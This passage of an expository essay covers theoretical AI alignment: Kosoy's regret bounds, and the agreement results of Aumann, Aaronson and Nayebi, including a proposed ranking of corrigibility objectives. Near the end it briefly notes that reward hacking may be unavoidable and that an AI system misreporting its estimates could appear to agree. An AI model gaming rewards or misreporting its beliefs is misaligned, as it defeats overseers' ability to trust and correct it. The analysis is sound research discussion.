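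*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), whose first author is Alex Appel, develops regret bounds for set-valued models in general. One kind of hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation. It predicts only that if the agent takes that action, the reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. It predicts nothing about other actions. The paper's upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow average regret to shrink like some power of the number of rounds. The bounds apply to the number of rounds an agent needs, not its computing time.

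Kosoy has also studied online learning in which the learner may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

Full infra-Bayesian theory uses more than credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements it in a finite setting, where each element of a belief consists of a probability measure and an added number called an offset. The offset records value in possibilities that later observations rule out, so that new information doesn't make the agent abandon a plan that was best from the start.

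### Objections to the agenda

Computing time is a serious obstacle. If traps are possible, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses. Kosoy proposes, as research directions, looking for approximation algorithms and for a richer language of hypotheses in which planning stays feasible.

Removing traps doesn't make every simple environment easy to learn. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that earns reward only after typing the right password. A password of 20 binary digits takes only 20 bits to describe, like a rule on the bank's list. But the agent learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, so it needs about half a million attempts on average. So no regret bound can depend only on the length of the environment's description. Kosoy suggests treating the password as chance rather than as something the agent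 should be able to learn, and measuring only the structured part of the environment's description.

Another objection is that modern AI systems don't look like Bayesian agents with lists of hypotheses. Kosoy replies that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior, even if nobody can yet describe that prior for deep networks. If she is right, the theory applies to modern systems in principle, but a guarantee for a particular system would still require finding its prior and its rate of learning.

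The conditions on the advisor are also open to doubt. The 2019 version of delegation still requires an advisor who never enters a trap, and people do make irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's method is to solve a simplified version of the problem first and then weaken its assumptions, and the 2019 version does weaken another condition. It requires only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action, whereas an earlier version required that action to be the advisor's most likely one.

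Some critics say that people have no utility function to learn because they behave irrationally. Kosoy points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational. She takes this as evidence that the irrationality comes from limited information, limited computation or noise, rather than from what they want. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. She disagrees with their claim that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, and is working on a measure of how well a policy fits the description of an agent with goals.

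Finally, most regret bounds concern a reward that the agent observes, while people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Replacing the unobserved quantity with its expected value given the observations doesn't solve the problem, because the expectation averages over many possible worlds, while the guarantee is supposed to hold in the actual one. Kosoy proposes reward functions defined on hidden states of the world, but even without traps an agent can't always learn to maximise them, because two worlds may produce the same observations and differ in how many people are ill.

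## Reaching approximate agreement among many people on many goals

The guarantees so far mostly involve one learner and one target, such as one person's reward function, but an AI system usually has to serve many people who care about many things. One way to study this problem is to ask how much people and AI systems must tell each other before they roughly agree. Here ε is the largest gap between two agents' estimates that still counts as agreement, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a wider gap.

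### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people can't "agree to disagree". Suppose they start with the same prior (the same probabilities for everything before they see any evidence), then see different evidence and update correctly. If their new estimates of some quantity are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

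For example, suppose an exam has one question worth two points and another worth one, and a student is equally likely to get each right or wrong. Alice has marked the first question and found it right, so she expects the student to earn 5/6 of the points. Bob has marked the second and found it wrong, so he expects 1/3. When Alice announces 5/6, Bob can tell that the first answer was right, and he changes his estimate to 2/3. When he announces 2/3, Alice can tell that the second answer was wrong, and she changes her estimate to 2/3 as well.

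The theorem's practical defect is that it gives no limit on how long such a conversation might last. Two people who told each other everything they knew would certainly agree, but that could take a lifetime. Aaronson first conjectured that this was why honest, rational people still disagree, but in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) he proved nearly the opposite.

### Agreement in a thousand messages

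Aaronson asks only that the two estimates, each between 0 and 1, come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates, they reach this point after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000.

The proof depends on an odd feature of such conversations, which is that neither person can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 is 90 percent, and Bob thinks it is 5 percent. Under Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90 percent, on average, once he has heard hers. It may turn out to be 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict which. The estimates therefore behave like a random walk between 0 and 1, with steps of about ε while the disagreement lasts. Such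 a walk reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps.

To make this exact, Aaronson tracks the average square of the estimates. After Alice speaks, the average square of Bob's new estimate exceeds the average square of Alice's by the average squared gap between them. In the exam example, the average square rises from 13/36 to 14/36, and Alice's estimate is always 1/6 away from Bob's new one. If the gap is wider than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) such messages are possible. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the result using only ε, with agreement reached after on the order of 1/ε steps.

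The bound doesn't depend on how much Alice and Bob know, and two bits per message are enough. Each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an imagined listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence. With messages this short, the proven upper bound is 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about three million in the example, though Aaronson didn't try to reduce the constant.

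Announcing estimates isn't always the best method. Aaronson constructs a case in which each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the conversation takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different protocol needs only two short ones. The best lower bound he could prove that holds for every protocol grows only as log(1/ε).

The δ in this result is a probability under the prior that Alice and Bob share, so it gives less protection than the δ in PAC learning, which holds for every distribution of cases. If that prior is badly wrong, the true state of the world may be one that both consider extremely unlikely, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Aaronson notes that, strictly speaking, the theorem shows that both people expect to agree when they start the conversation.

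### Many agents and many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this approach to N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. For example, the states could be conversations with a chatbot, and one objective could score how well the chatbot protects privacy. The agents don't need a common prior. They reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

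Nayebi's main lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. For 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, this is 1,000 × 100 × 6.64, or about 664,000 bits, up to a constant factor.

The argument starts with Aaronson's lower bound for one pair. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a private number between 0 and 1 and want to estimate the average. If Alice sends t bits, Bob can receive at most 2^t different messages, and each leaves a range of possible values for her number. Aaronson shows that the probability that their estimates agree to within ε is at most 4ε × 2^t. With ε = 0.01, four bits give at most 64 percent. To agree with 90 percent probability, Alice and Bob must therefore each send at least five bits.

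*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, applies this to every pair of agents. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs (45 for ten agents), which gives the total its N² factor. The M objectives are independent of each other, so the total is also proportional to M.

Adding up the bits for every pair assumes that no message helps more than one pair, which seems too strong. Suppose ten agents hold private numbers and the objective is the average of all ten. Nine of them can send their numbers to the tenth, rounded to 8 bits, and the tenth can send the rounded average back to each. All ten are then within 0.01 of each other after 18 messages, or 144 bits. With 100 agents, this method takes 1,584 bits, while 6.64 bits for every pair would come to about 33,000, because the method's total grows in proportion to N rather than N². Nayebi states the bound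 for all possible protocols, but the pair-by-pair argument supports N² growth only for protocols in which each pair has to settle its differences separately.

This matters less because Nayebi regards M as the main bottleneck. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary for a general audience, he points out that people often don't care whether AI systems agree with each other, as long as the systems agree with people. In that case, N² falls to N.

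### How large the number is

Nayebi concludes that aligning AI systems with "all human values" is intractable, and calls this a no-free-lunch principle. The table shows the formula's value for 10 agents and ε = 0.01, ignoring the constant factor.

| Objectives | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,322 | 415 bytes |
| 1,000 | 664,000 | 83 kilobytes |
| 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) | 713 billion | 89 gigabytes |

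A thousand objectives look tractable, since 83 kilobytes is less than the text of a short novel. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is exponential, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state of the world. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ objectives, and no feasible amount of communication would be enough. This resembles the VC-dimension lower bound for arbitrary rules. But human values may have far more structure than an arbitrary rule, and the theorem can't show whether they do.

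One reader of the summary objected that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Human values might be large and complicated but almost entirely deducible from a language model's initial training text, so that people would only have to point to them afterwards. Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and that the model must already have learned to distinguish those possibilities during training. The reader accepted this but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits. By the formula above, that would cover about 1.5 trillion objectives, if the text contained the right information about them. The objection weakens the step from "many bits" to "intractable", but it doesn't refute the lower bound.

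### Upper bounds and the cost of different priors

Agreement is always possible in Nayebi's model. His algorithm takes each objective in turn. The agents exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, which takes on the order of N²D messages. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's method. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the algorithm divides δ among the objectives and the pairs. The number of messages for all M objectives is at most on the order of

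M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With 1,000 objectives, 10 agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 10²², far larger than the general lower bound.

The bounds come closer together for a narrower class of protocols. In these, each bit changes the likelihood of a message by at most a constant factor, and the agents first establish a common prior by a method due to the economists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet. Such protocols need at least on the order of

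M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are at the start. If D is 2³⁰ and ν is 0.1, this is about 11 trillion bits, compared with 664,000 from the general bound. Almost all of the cost comes from reconciling the priors over every state. This matches the first term of the upper bound, and it grows with D even if there is only one objective. A protocol that aimed directly at close estimates, without first establishing a common prior, might avoid that cost.

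### Agents with limited computation

A perfectly rational agent has to calculate expectations over every state, which is impossible when a state takes 10,000 bits to describe. Aaronson therefore considers agents that can only evaluate the function at a given state and draw random states consistent with what they or the other agent knew at the start. Sampling gives approximate expectations, but when an estimate lies almost exactly on the boundary between two possible messages, a tiny error can change which one the agent sends. Aaronson has the agents add random noise to their messages, which hides small errors.

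Two such agents could easily agree by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2. Aaronson avoids this by requiring that nobody, even with unlimited computing power, could reliably distinguish their conversation from one between perfectly rational agents. His method meets this standard in time that is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶) but doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

For many agents with different priors, Nayebi's bound on the time is also exponential in the number of states. Even with two agents, a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, his formula gives a number with about 19 trillion digits, which he compares with the 80-digit number of atoms in the universe. But this is an upper bound for one method of imitating perfect rationality, so it doesn't show that ordinary agents need that long to come within 1/2 of each other.

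Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods based on this kind of sampling. If two agents' priors differ by a small amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. A difference of one in a million would mean about a million samples. ν can be exponentially small in D. He infers that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are very many states.

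The rare borrower created the same difficulty for the bank, but the inference requires a further step. Before either agent has any private evidence, a difference of one in a million between their priors can change an expected score by at most about the same amount, so the agents already agree to within any reasonable ε. The unsampled state, like the overestimated action in the previous section, becomes dangerous if an agent seeks it out. Nayebi's theorem concerns sampling and doesn't include such an agent.

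### Choosing fewer objectives

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi says his operating principle is that people should avoid in practice anything that is inefficient even for ideal, cooperative agents. He therefore advises developers to choose a small set of values for each setting. A coding assistant, for example, needs to write working, well-documented code but doesn't need to solve morality. He also advises developers to focus tests on the situations where mistakes would be most harmful, since they can't test every state.

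He proposes corrigibility as a small set of objectives that nearly everyone could accept. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. His version ranks five separate objectives in this order: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the assigned task. The system may never sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one. Agreeing on five objectives takes about 3,300 bits by the formula in the table.

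A reader doubted that strict priorities would work, because a system that maximises expected values will in practice consider only the first priority unless it is certain how its actions affect that one. Nayebi answered that the four safety objectives test a single step and don't depend on long-range predictions. The reader agreed that this works in theory, but thought the challenge was building a system that is short-sighted in the right way. Another reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" on the list. Nayebi said that the objective about irreversible effects could include it, which shows that a short list can leave a lot to how each item is interpreted.

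The advice to test dangerous situations first seems sound even without the theorems. The theorems give less support to the advice to keep the list short, because the effort needed to reach agreement rises only in proportion to M, so the bound gives no point at which a list becomes too long. Leaving a value off the list makes agreement easier, but people may still care about that value.

### What agreement on expectations leaves out

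In Nayebi's model, all agents use the same scoring function for each objective. They may have different evidence and priors, but they disagree only about which state they are in. But two people who weigh liberty and equality differently would score the same state differently even if they knew everything about it. The model can include them if "how Alice would score this" and "how Bob would score this" are separate objectives, though everyone could then agree on both scores without agreeing on what to do.

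Agents can also agree on a false estimate. Aaronson explicitly sets aside whether the agents' expectations match reality. An AI system and its users could agree to within ε because the users learned from the system, the system learned from the users, or both started with the same mistake. The criterion also covers only beliefs, so a system could predict people's scores perfectly but have no tendency to act on them.

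Even a small ε can be too large for rare disasters. With ε = 0.01, two agents count as agreeing even if one considers a catastrophe impossible and the other gives it a 1 percent chance. Reducing ε to one in a million triples the general lower bound, but it multiplies the second term of the upper bound by 100 million.

Agents can instead try to agree on the best action. Nayebi's framework covers this case if the function records which action is best. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a protocol in which agents tell each other which action they expect to be best. The number of bits they exchange can be arbitrarily large even in games of low complexity, and the benefit of agreeing can fall exponentially as the game's communication complexity grows.

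All these results assume that the agents are honest and follow the protocol. Nayebi argues that lies, noise and limited rationality can only make agreement harder, so his lower bounds should still apply in practice. That is reasonable for the worst case, but his theorems prove only that some objectives are difficult, and the ones people care about may be easier. The upper bounds don't carry over to dishonest agents, because an AI system that misreports its estimates can appear to agree after the first message.

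Nayebi drops the common prior but keeps another of Aumann's assumptions, that each agent knows what every other agent would know in each possible state. Without this assumption, Bob couldn't work out what Alice's announcement implies about her evidence. Aaronson justifies it by arguing that a full description of the world includes everyone's state of mind. He admits that this runs into the difficulty from the previous section, that an agent can't exactly model another agent that is modelling it. He doesn't resolve this, but suggests that only a small part of what each agent knows is likely to matter in any one conversation.
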